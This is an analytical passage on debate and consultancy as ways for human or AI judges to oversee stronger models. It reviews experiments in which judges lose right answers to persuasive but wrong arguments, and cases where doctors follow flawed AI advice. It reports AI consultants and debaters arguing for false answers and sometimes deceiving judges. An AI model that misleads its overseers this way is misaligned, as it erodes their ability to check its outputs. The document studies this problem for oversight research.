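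Asking human judges the same question repeatedly works poorly because they remember their earlier answers. An experimenter can instead reword the question and ask it again some days later, or have many similar people answer each question and treat the questions that nearly all get right as known. Stated confidence is an easier substitute to collect, and Rahman and colleagues also broke their results down by confidence, but it was not a good guide to accuracy in their experiment. They assessed it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The judges' first answers scored 0.272 before debate and 0.266 before consultancy, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The score improved to 0.231 after debate and worsened to 0.335 after consultancy.

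### Loss and correction rates on easier and harder questions

Break-even accuracy is most useful for prediction. If a protocol has been harmless for judges who start at 65% accuracy, the formula predicts its effect on judges who start at 90%, assuming c and h stay the same.

One experiment tests the assumption, but only with the questions held fixed. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same questions each time, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the starting answers right, then let it revise the answers repeatedly. Its accuracy always moved towards the same final value, as the formula predicts. This shows that the accounting works when starting accuracy changes for some reason other than difficulty, but not that a judge resists a bad argument equally well on easy and hard questions.

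The rates vary with the questions. The following table uses Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 Turbo, which again simply answered each question a second time. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects.

| Test | Right at first | Loss rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 88% | 92.1% |
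| MMLU | 84.3% | 11.6% | 49.6% | 81% | 82.3% |
| BoolQ | 80.5% | 12.2% | 40.6% | 77% | 78.6% |

Based on the rates measured on BoolQ, accuracy on GSM8K should have fallen by almost 9 points. It fell by 1.5, because the model rarely abandoned right answers to problems it found easy. Fixed rates can therefore exaggerate the harm on easy questions.

These tests differ in more than difficulty, and starting accuracy alone does not determine the loss and correction rates. Llama 3 8B began with nearly the same accuracy on MMLU (62.2%) and BoolQ (62.3%). It lost 5.1% of its right answers on MMLU and 14.0% on BoolQ, and corrected 13.1% of its wrong answers on MMLU and 29.8% on BoolQ.

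When a set mixes easy and hard questions, a break-even accuracy calculated from the overall h and c may not apply to either group. Most of the right answers come from easy questions and most of the wrong ones from hard questions, so h mainly describes the easy questions and c the hard ones.

It can even recommend the wrong policy for both. Consider a workload of 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

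| | Right alone | Losses | Corrections | Net change | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 | 6 | +2 | 86% |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 10 | −5 | 40% |
| Together | 130 | 19 | 16 | −3 | 61% |

The protocol helps on the easy questions, where the judge alone scores 80%, and does harm on the hard ones, where the judge alone scores 50%. This could happen if the judge can check the arguments on easy questions but can't follow them on hard ones. The break-even accuracy of 61% would wrongly suggest using the protocol on the hard questions and avoiding it on the easy ones.

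The remedy is to group the questions by how often the judge gets them right over repeated unaided attempts, and to measure losses and corrections separately in each group. Easy questions produce few wrong answers, so the estimate of the correction rate c will be imprecise. If the judge gets 190 of 200 right and the protocol corrects 5 of the other 10, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 19% to 81%. This uncertainty has little effect on the decision, because corrections can add at most 5 percentage points to accuracy on these questions. The loss rate matters far more, and 190 right answers are enough to estimate it fairly well.

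### Working from published averages

Many papers report accuracy with and without help but not how many answers changed in each direction. If accuracy is p without help and falls to q with it, losses must make up at least p − q of all questions. They cannot exceed p, because only right answers can turn wrong, or 1 − q, because every lost answer is wrong at the end.

These limits can be wide. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. These two averages alone allow for losses on 6.3% to 21.1% of questions, which means a loss rate between about 7% and 25%, and for any correction rate from 0% to 100%. At the upper limits, the judge would have corrected all of its mistakes after the debate but lost about a quarter of its right answers.

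*What's the Harm?* (2022) treats the general problem of estimating how many individuals a change harms when only average effects are observable. It points out that a change with an average effect of zero may still harm many people, and shows how information about subgroups can narrow the possible range. For example, if overall accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, there could be as few as 2 losses per 100 questions. But if that drop combines a fall from 98% to 90% on the easier half of the questions with a rise from 62% to 66% on the harder half, there must be at least 4 losses per 100 questions overall on the easier half alone. Results broken down by difficulty or subject therefore give more information about harm than the overall average does, even if a paper never counts individual changes.

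Results for two groups with different starting accuracies also allow an estimate of both rates, if one is prepared to assume that the groups share them. The formula can be rewritten as

q = c + (1 − c − h)p,

which is a straight line. If one group goes from 60% to 66% and another from 90% to 84%, the slope is 0.6 and the line meets the vertical axis at 30%. So c is 30% and h is 10%, as in the first example. A third group provides a check. If it starts at 75% and also ends near 75%, the assumption has survived one test. If it ends at 82%, the groups do not share the same rates and the estimates are wrong.

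Papers on consultancy often report accuracy separately for consultants assigned the right answer and those assigned the wrong one. Suppose judges score 80% alone, 92% with right consultants and 50% with wrong ones. If the researchers assigned the sides at random, wrong consultants must have overturned at least 30 of every 80 right answers, or 37.5%, and right consultants must have corrected at least 12 of every 20 wrong answers, or 60%. These figures are exact if wrong consultants never correct a judge and right consultants never mislead one. Otherwise, they are minimums.

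The separate averages also give a rough forecast of judge accuracy when the consultant chooses its own side. If the consultant is wrong one time in ten, the judges in this example would average about 88%, compared with 71% when sides are assigned evenly. That forecast is too high if the consultant tends to be wrong on the same questions as the judge, because the judge is then less likely to know the right answer when the consultant argues for a wrong one.

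## Where AI judges did worse than alone

Most early tests of debate with model judges used reading comprehension questions and hid the text from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended these tests to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants, and the four judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debate helped some judges and harmed others. All of these models are weak by current standards, but newer judges have shown the same split.

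### Nine tasks and four judges

Every question offered one right answer and one wrong one. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In five others, the judge had the same information as the debaters. These five covered exam questions in many subjects, graduate-level science, questions that invite common misconceptions, artificial logic puzzles and school arithmetic. The ninth task used exam questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. On a separate set of 100 arithmetic word problems, debate did not consistently make four judges, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, more accurate than answering directly.

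| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden from the judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no information gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, debate made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy (p = 0.11). Consultancy with assigned sides made the judge significantly less accurate than when it answered alone. Consultancy also did worse than debate on the five text tasks without an information gap.

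Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. They set aside the result for Gemini Pro 1.5 because its debaters were no stronger than the judge, so the test poorly represents overseeing a stronger system. The results for the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, suggest that debate helps a little or not at all. This reading is reasonable, but it does not explain why Gemini Pro 1.5 became less accurate, since debaters that couldn't teach it anything should have left its accuracy unchanged.

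Judges did about as well after one round of arguments as after three, and adding six worked examples to their prompt did not significantly improve their accuracy. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either had no clear effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who write out their own reasoning attend less to better reasoning in the transcript.

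They also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Of the 12 about logic puzzles, 11 went wrong because the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The 12 mistakes on questions about misconceptions were more varied, but in six the question was ambiguous and the debater defending the wrong answer found a reading that supported it. Checking for ambiguity would help anyone testing a protocol on their own questions, because some of the apparent losses may come from bad wording.

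### When the stronger model picks its side

Kenton and colleagues also looked at open consultancy by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. The accuracy of Gemini's direct answers ranged from 71% on the image questions to 88% on the questions with a hidden article.

Judges were about as likely to agree with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. They scored well overall because the consultant was usually right, but they caught few of its mistakes. They caught fewer when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it, probably because a strong model makes its mistakes on harder questions, where the judge is also less likely to know the answer. Tests with assigned sides will therefore overstate how well a judge can catch an adviser's real mistakes.

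The researchers then sorted the ordinary debates in the same way, by whether the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 would have chosen was right. When that answer was wrong, judges who saw a debate rejected it much more often than judges who heard only a consultant, but when it was right, they accepted it somewhat less often. On questions without an information gap, the two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. Someone who wants the most right answers today might therefore prefer the consultant, while someone who mainly wants to catch the stronger model's mistakes might prefer debate.

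### Claims about ten technologies

Carro and colleagues tested newer judges in 2026 and published how many answers changed in each direction. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research and then gave up on the idea as unworkable. No outside experts checked the statements.

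Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges could see everything the debaters could. The table shows results for five commercial models that had no instructions about what to believe. The loss and correction rates are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right alone | Right after debate | Losses | Corrections | Loss rate | Correction rate |
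|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 | 5 | 10.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 | 8 | 6.4% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 | 10 | 6.1% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 | 13 | 1.2% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 | 6 | 0% | 43% |

A split as uneven as Claude Sonnet 4's would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, but Carro and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests they ran, which raised the p-value to 0.068. After the same kind of adjustment, the gain for GPT-5.2 was significant (p = 0.044) and the changes for the other three judges were not. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values indicate, because each judge saw almost every pair of statements twice, with the arguments in a different order, and two verdicts on the same pair are unlikely to be fully independent.

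Consultancy with assigned sides reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). The judge lost 22 right answers and corrected 7 wrong ones. The consultant would have opposed about half of the judge's 162 right answers and half of its 30 wrong ones. If the judge changed its mind only when the consultant disagreed, it abandoned about 27% of the right answers the consultant opposed and about 47% of the wrong ones. So it could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. At those rates, a consultant who was right 90% of the time would have raised the judge's accuracy to about 89%, provided the consultant's mistakes were unrelated to the judge's. A consultant would need to be right about 76% of the time to avoid lowering the judge's accuracy.

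The judges' instructions changed between the first answer and the verdict after the debate, which could have affected both the gains and the losses. The first prompt asked only for a choice and a confidence score, while the verdict prompt told the judge to think step by step and explain its reasoning first. Some of GPT-5.2's gain may therefore have come from the extra reasoning. The verdict prompt that Carro and colleagues print, which they wrote for judges with an assigned belief, also tells judges not to rely on general knowledge. If the other judges received the same instruction, it could explain some of Claude Sonnet 4's losses. Asking judges for a second answer under the verdict instructions, but without a debate, would have measured both effects.

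### Small judges that favoured the first argument

Three small open models became less accurate after the debates. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's fall was statistically significant.

Much of this harm came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right in 83.3% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and in 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. When the argument for the true statement came first, Llama was more accurate than when it answered alone.

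We can estimate the effect of order by assuming that a judge picks whichever side comes first in some share of debates and decides the rest in some other way. That share equals the gap in accuracy between the two orders, which is about 40% for both models. In the remaining debates, Llama would have been right about 72% of the time, close to its accuracy alone, so order can account for nearly all of its losses. Gemma would have been right only about 46% of the time. Order alone would have lowered Gemma's accuracy from 72% to about 63%, so the rest of its fall to 47.5% needs another explanation, such as an inability to follow the arguments.

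Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4, at least when it judged with an assigned belief. In the 2024 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favoured the argument in one position, and did so more in debate than when answering directly, which may partly explain why debate harmed Gemma 7B. They concluded that experimenters need only randomise the order, since showing every debate in both orders did not change average accuracy. Randomising is enough to estimate a judge's accuracy fairly, but a judge deciding a real question usually sees the arguments in only one order, so a bias that cancels out in the average still produces wrong verdicts.

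### People who read the same debates

Carro and colleagues also recruited people as judges. In one group, 92 people answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). They corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers and changed 4 of 38 right answers to wrong ones. Another 232 people did the same and then discussed the debates in groups. Before the discussion, their accuracy had risen by less, 11 points in one condition and 4 in the other. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. They corrected 35% of their wrong answers and changed 16% of their right answers to wrong ones.

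After consultancy, accuracy among 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. They gave up 18 of 41 right answers and corrected 16 of 39 wrong ones, so they were about equally likely to change their minds whether they had been right or wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the claim they had assessed beforehand. The confidence interval for the 58.4% figure ran from 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether what people learned from a debate carried over to related questions.

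The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements through debate, with weaker AI models, which do not. Much of that contrast comes from the groups' different starting accuracies. The first 92 people had a loss rate of 10.5%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4's. Their correction rate was higher, at 35% compared with 18%, but they had many more wrong answers to correct. Claude's rates would raise the accuracy of a judge starting at 41.3% by about 6 points. The rates for those 92 people would lower the accuracy of a judge starting at 85.3% by about 4 points, and the rates for all 324 people would lower it by about 8.

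These calculations assume fixed rates. That assumption is doubtful here because many of the people's right answers must have been guesses. But the experiment gives no reason to think that people resist an argument for a wrong answer better than Claude Sonnet 4 does. It would be a mistake to expect a 16-point gain from human experts who already get most of their questions right.

### Judges with instructions to believe something false

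The commercial models knew most of the answers on their own, so to create judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues gave each model a belief about the general topic. The belief was true in half the cases and false in the rest. They might tell a judge that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and they instructed it to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". In a later prompt, they allowed the judge to revise the belief if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

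The method changed the first answers as intended. When assigned a false belief, GPT-5.2 was right only 16.7% of the time before the debate and 5.6% afterwards. With no assigned belief, it had scored 90.4% on the same set of debates. GPT-5.2 probably treated the false belief as a role to play, and one of the debaters gave it better arguments for that role. It is unlikely that the debates persuaded it of the truth in one case and of the falsehood in the other.

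The table shows how many of the models' own mistakes and how many prompt-induced mistakes the judges corrected after a debate. Comparing the two gives a rough check.

| Judge | Own mistakes corrected | Induced mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 42 of 163 (26%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 40 of 191 (21%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 6 of 165 (4%) |
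| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |

Every judge corrected a smaller share of the induced mistakes than of the models' own mistakes. This is surprising because the models usually answered correctly without the prompt, so the induced mistakes should have been easier to correct. The most natural explanation is that the judges were following instructions. But a model's own mistakes may include close calls where any new argument could change the answer, and the counts in the first column are small.

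A judge's change of answer under these conditions is also hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief, went from 3.5% to 20.2% correct. The true side's arguments may have persuaded it, or it may have dropped the role once a debater mentioned facts it already knew. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found the instructions contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how the judges resolved the contradiction.

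Judges instructed to hold a true belief lost a smaller share of their right answers than judges with no assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 4% instead of 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost none. But nobody could give that instruction on a real question without already knowing the truth.

Assigned beliefs also complicate the comparison between debate and consultancy. After consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its assigned belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge deferred to a single adviser whatever its own belief. However, the judge sees its earlier answer in their verdict prompt for debate but not in the one for consultancy. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is much less likely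 to abandon an answer it can see, so the difference may be partly due to the prompts as well as the second debater.

With the small open models, the researchers also tried changing the judge's internal activity directly. They identified a pattern that distinguished a persona likely to hold the belief, such as an astronomer or someone with a fear of flying, from the model's ordinary behaviour. They then kept that pattern from falling below a set level. Used alone, this method barely instilled false beliefs in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma it damaged what the model already knew, and even judges with a supposedly well-informed persona scored 61.5% before the debate, compared with 72.3% for the unmodified model. Judges lost 8 to 11 points on average after debate, whichever method the researchers used.

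The results without assigned beliefs are the ones to use for estimating harm on a real workload. Averaging over true and false assigned beliefs can hide large changes in accuracy. GPT-5.2's average rose only from 51.5% to 52.5% with debate, because a 13-point gain with true beliefs offset an 11-point fall with false ones. Harder questions that the judge gets wrong without any prompting would be a better source of wrong first answers than assigned false beliefs.

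### Starting accuracy, judge strength and the gap to the debaters

Starting accuracy alone does not determine whether debate helps. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 began within half a point of each other and then moved about 6 points in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest starting accuracy and lost none of its 184 right answers, although a true loss rate of up to about 2% could easily produce that result. A judge's ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones determines whether it loses right answers after starting high.

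The results partly support the idea that stronger judges do better. The small open models lost the most accuracy, and among the five commercial models, the two newest, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, had by far the lowest loss rates. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and in the 2024 experiment the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, became less accurate on the text questions without an information gap, while the weaker GPT-3.5 improved.

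Carro and colleagues tentatively favour the explanation that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. On this view, a much weaker judge cannot evaluate the debaters' arguments, and one nearly as capable has little to learn from them. This would explain the results for both of the judges that debate harmed in 2024, and for Claude Sonnet 4 if it was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5.

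Two results don't fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have been even closer to the debaters in ability, yet its accuracy rose. People also gained accuracy while the small models lost it, even though Carro and colleagues presume that the gap was largest for people. Part of the difficulty is that the researchers judged the gap from general benchmarks and did not report how often the debaters would have answered these questions correctly. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a more specific condition than being a stronger model overall.

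Kenton and colleagues also varied the strength of the debaters, having Gemini Pro 1.5 judge models that ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. The choice of debater made little difference to the judge's accuracy on questions with no information gap, but it mattered more when the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In this 2024 experiment, information the judge lacked gave debaters a clearer advantage than being a stronger model did.

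For a similar reason, debate may be safer on questions that depend on a recognisable fact than on those that require the judge to follow a long argument, though neither experiment tested this directly. In a debate about supersonic flight, a judge who had half forgotten that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 might recognise the fact when a debater mentioned it. A logic puzzle requires the judge to work through each step, and Gemini Pro 1.5 often failed to do so even when a debater had pointed to the error.

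A judge may also become less accurate because it comes from the same model family as the debaters, whatever its ability. Gemini Pro 1.5 became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself, as did Claude Sonnet 4 when it judged debates between copies of another Claude model. The two judges with the clearest gains in 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, came from different developers than their debaters. A judge trained on similar data may share the debaters' misconceptions or find their style of argument unusually convincing. This cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-4o did not gain from debaters of another family. Having Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both judge debates between two GPT models, on the same claims, would show whether the harm depends on the judge alone or on how the judge and debaters are paired.

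## Where human judges did worse than alone

In the study by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading debates, but their accuracy started near 50%, so they had few right answers that could change to wrong ones. In two earlier experiments, human judges started well above 50%, and reading arguments from both sides did not improve their accuracy.

### Ninety seconds with a long story

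For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue over questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer that earlier readers had found plausible. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose the right answer they had argued for, and 50 cents each time a judge chose the wrong answer they had argued for.

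The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could open the whole story but had no time to read it. They saw the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with quotations and arguments. The table shows their accuracy, grouped by which earlier readers had found the wrong answer plausible.

| Who found the wrong answer plausible | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
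|---|---|---|---|
| People who skimmed the story | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who read all of it | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Judges who saw the story, quotations and arguments were 1 to 5 points more accurate than judges with only the story, so the debate as a whole did not make judges less accurate than they were alone. But judges who saw all three were about 2 to 5 points less accurate than judges who saw the story and quotations without the arguments. The quotations were also a form of help, because the writers had picked them to support their arguments. The benefit seems to have come from the quotations, while the arguments added nothing and may have lowered accuracy slightly.

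Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ in length. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them as misleading. These judges were about as accurate as those who used the arguments.

### Adding rebuttals and a reason to abstain

The writers in that experiment never answered each other, so the same group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges were the 16 most accurate freelancers from a trial group of 32 and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain both times. In the comparison condition, judges saw the story and the quotations but no arguments.

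At first, the payments favored answering over abstaining whenever a judge was at least 60% sure. The judges were more confident than expected, so Parrish and colleagues raised that threshold to 75%. The table gives the final answers, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Incentive to abstain | Arguments | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
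| Weak | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weak | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Strong | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

With the weak incentive, judges did best without arguments. Those who read arguments were also more often wrong with high confidence. But the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared with the strong incentive. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when less depends on the answer. Practice could also explain the change, because the judges had already completed the weak-incentive rounds.

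The rebuttals made little difference. With the weak incentive, the share of right answers fell from 72.8% after the opening arguments to 72.2% after the rebuttals. With the strong incentive, it rose by about four points, but it also rose by more than three points among judges who read no arguments, so most of that gain came from a second look at the question.

Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 for quality on average. The choice of questions may have mattered more, because some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and several of the researchers thought both answers to these were arguably defensible.

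### Skilled debaters and hidden stories

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but hid the stories from the judges. Most of their debaters came from a university debating team. Their judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.04). The consultancies began about four months after the debates, with a partly different group of people.

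No group of judges answered without help. But the probabilities judges gave at the start were almost always close to 50%, so neither protocol made them less accurate than they would have been alone.

Judges' accuracy with a consultant depended heavily on which answer the consultant defended. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right about 60% of the time. Consultants defended each answer about equally often, so judges must have been right in about 88% of the sessions where the consultant defended the right one. GPT-4 deceived judges much less often. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough for judges to tell which side it was on.

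Unlike accuracy, the scoring rule in this experiment took account of how sure the judges were. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they asked for. A judge who answered 50% immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, −1.24 in consultancies with people, and −1.20 in debates between copies of GPT-4. In the last two conditions, judges would have scored higher on average by answering 50% immediately.

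The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the −1.24, so without it the judges in consultancy would have scored about −1.04 or slightly worse. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always gave a probability of 74% would have scored −0.83 before the penalty. The difference of about 0.2 came from overconfidence, which cancelled the judges' gain in accuracy and made their probabilities no more useful than a coin toss.

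### An adviser who is usually right

The judges in that experiment knew a consultant would be wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues studied a more familiar situation, in which people knew the model was right most of the time. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5, and answered again. GPT-3.5's own answers, collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

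Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's mistakes seem to have badly misled people. On the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, people were right only 72 times, or 37.5%. On the other 576, they must have been right about 82% of the time. Recchia and colleagues do not report unaided accuracy separately for the two kinds of question, but 37.5% is worse than a coin toss and far below the 55% that people scored alone on the full set.

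People caught the model's mistakes even less often than those 72 right answers suggest. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had given the wrong answer earlier but supported the right one during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the right answer together from its replies. Most of the remaining 12 were slips or guesses.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. But they were more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong (p < 0.001), with no matching loss on the questions it had got right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar advantage when model judges read debates, although their judges accepted fewer of the stronger model's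 right answers. Seeing both arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate than those of the other group, who had confidently followed a model that was usually right.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

The second study gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question they gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a third. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them research whether its answer was right.

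The research questions did not help. Freelancers with them scored 73%, and those without scored 74% (p = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the research questions did slightly worse (p = 0.027), but there was no significant difference in the second wave, whose members earned a bonus for each right answer. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

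Compared with freelancers who worked without the research questions, those who had them were swayed less by GPT-4's answer when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after the web search.

Ten other people searched the web without seeing any AI advice. They averaged 73%, so the advice made no visible difference on average. Because there were only ten of them, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 64% to 82%. This group is still a better baseline than the freelancers' first guesses, because it had the same chance to search.

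Scores varied much more in the group without advice, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 points for freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points over 48 questions. Two of the ten people without advice scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who had advice, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The advice may have moved everyone's scores towards GPT-4's own 75%, which would raise weak researchers' scores and lower those of strong ones. The group without advice was too small to establish this, and Recchia and colleagues had not assigned people to it at random.

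### Why an earlier experiment looked better

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested people on exam questions from many subjects and reading questions about long stories. Those who talked with a language model outscored both the model and those who worked alone. Recchia and colleagues later reviewed the transcripts to find out how.

On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on the reading questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

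This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of about 55. The model gets 30 of those 40 right and 45 of the other 60, for a score of 75. Together they score 85, the person's 40 plus the model's 45, although the person caught none of the model's mistakes on the other 60. If a newer model also gets all 40 of the person's answers right, the person adds nothing.

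But the number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation. People probably send more messages about hard questions, and they get hard questions wrong more often no matter how they use the model. The transcripts therefore don't show that long conversations misled people. They also don't show whether the 2022 gain required any skill at judging the model's claims.

### Doctors with wrong advice

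A doctor who consults an AI system usually receives one recommendation and no opposing argument. This resembles consultancy, except that the doctor has less reason to expect deception. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual references. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

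Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed set. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice accuracy on those cases fell to about 62%. The physicians could ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

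Half of the flawed set was wrong, so the trial resembles consultancy with assigned sides. But it had no group without AI advice, and some of the 14-point difference may come from correct advice helping the control group. The trial therefore doesn't show how much wrong advice lowered physicians below their unassisted performance.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment that did have such a baseline, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

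Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which helped establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The following figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The last column is calculated from the other two, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

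| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Average over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

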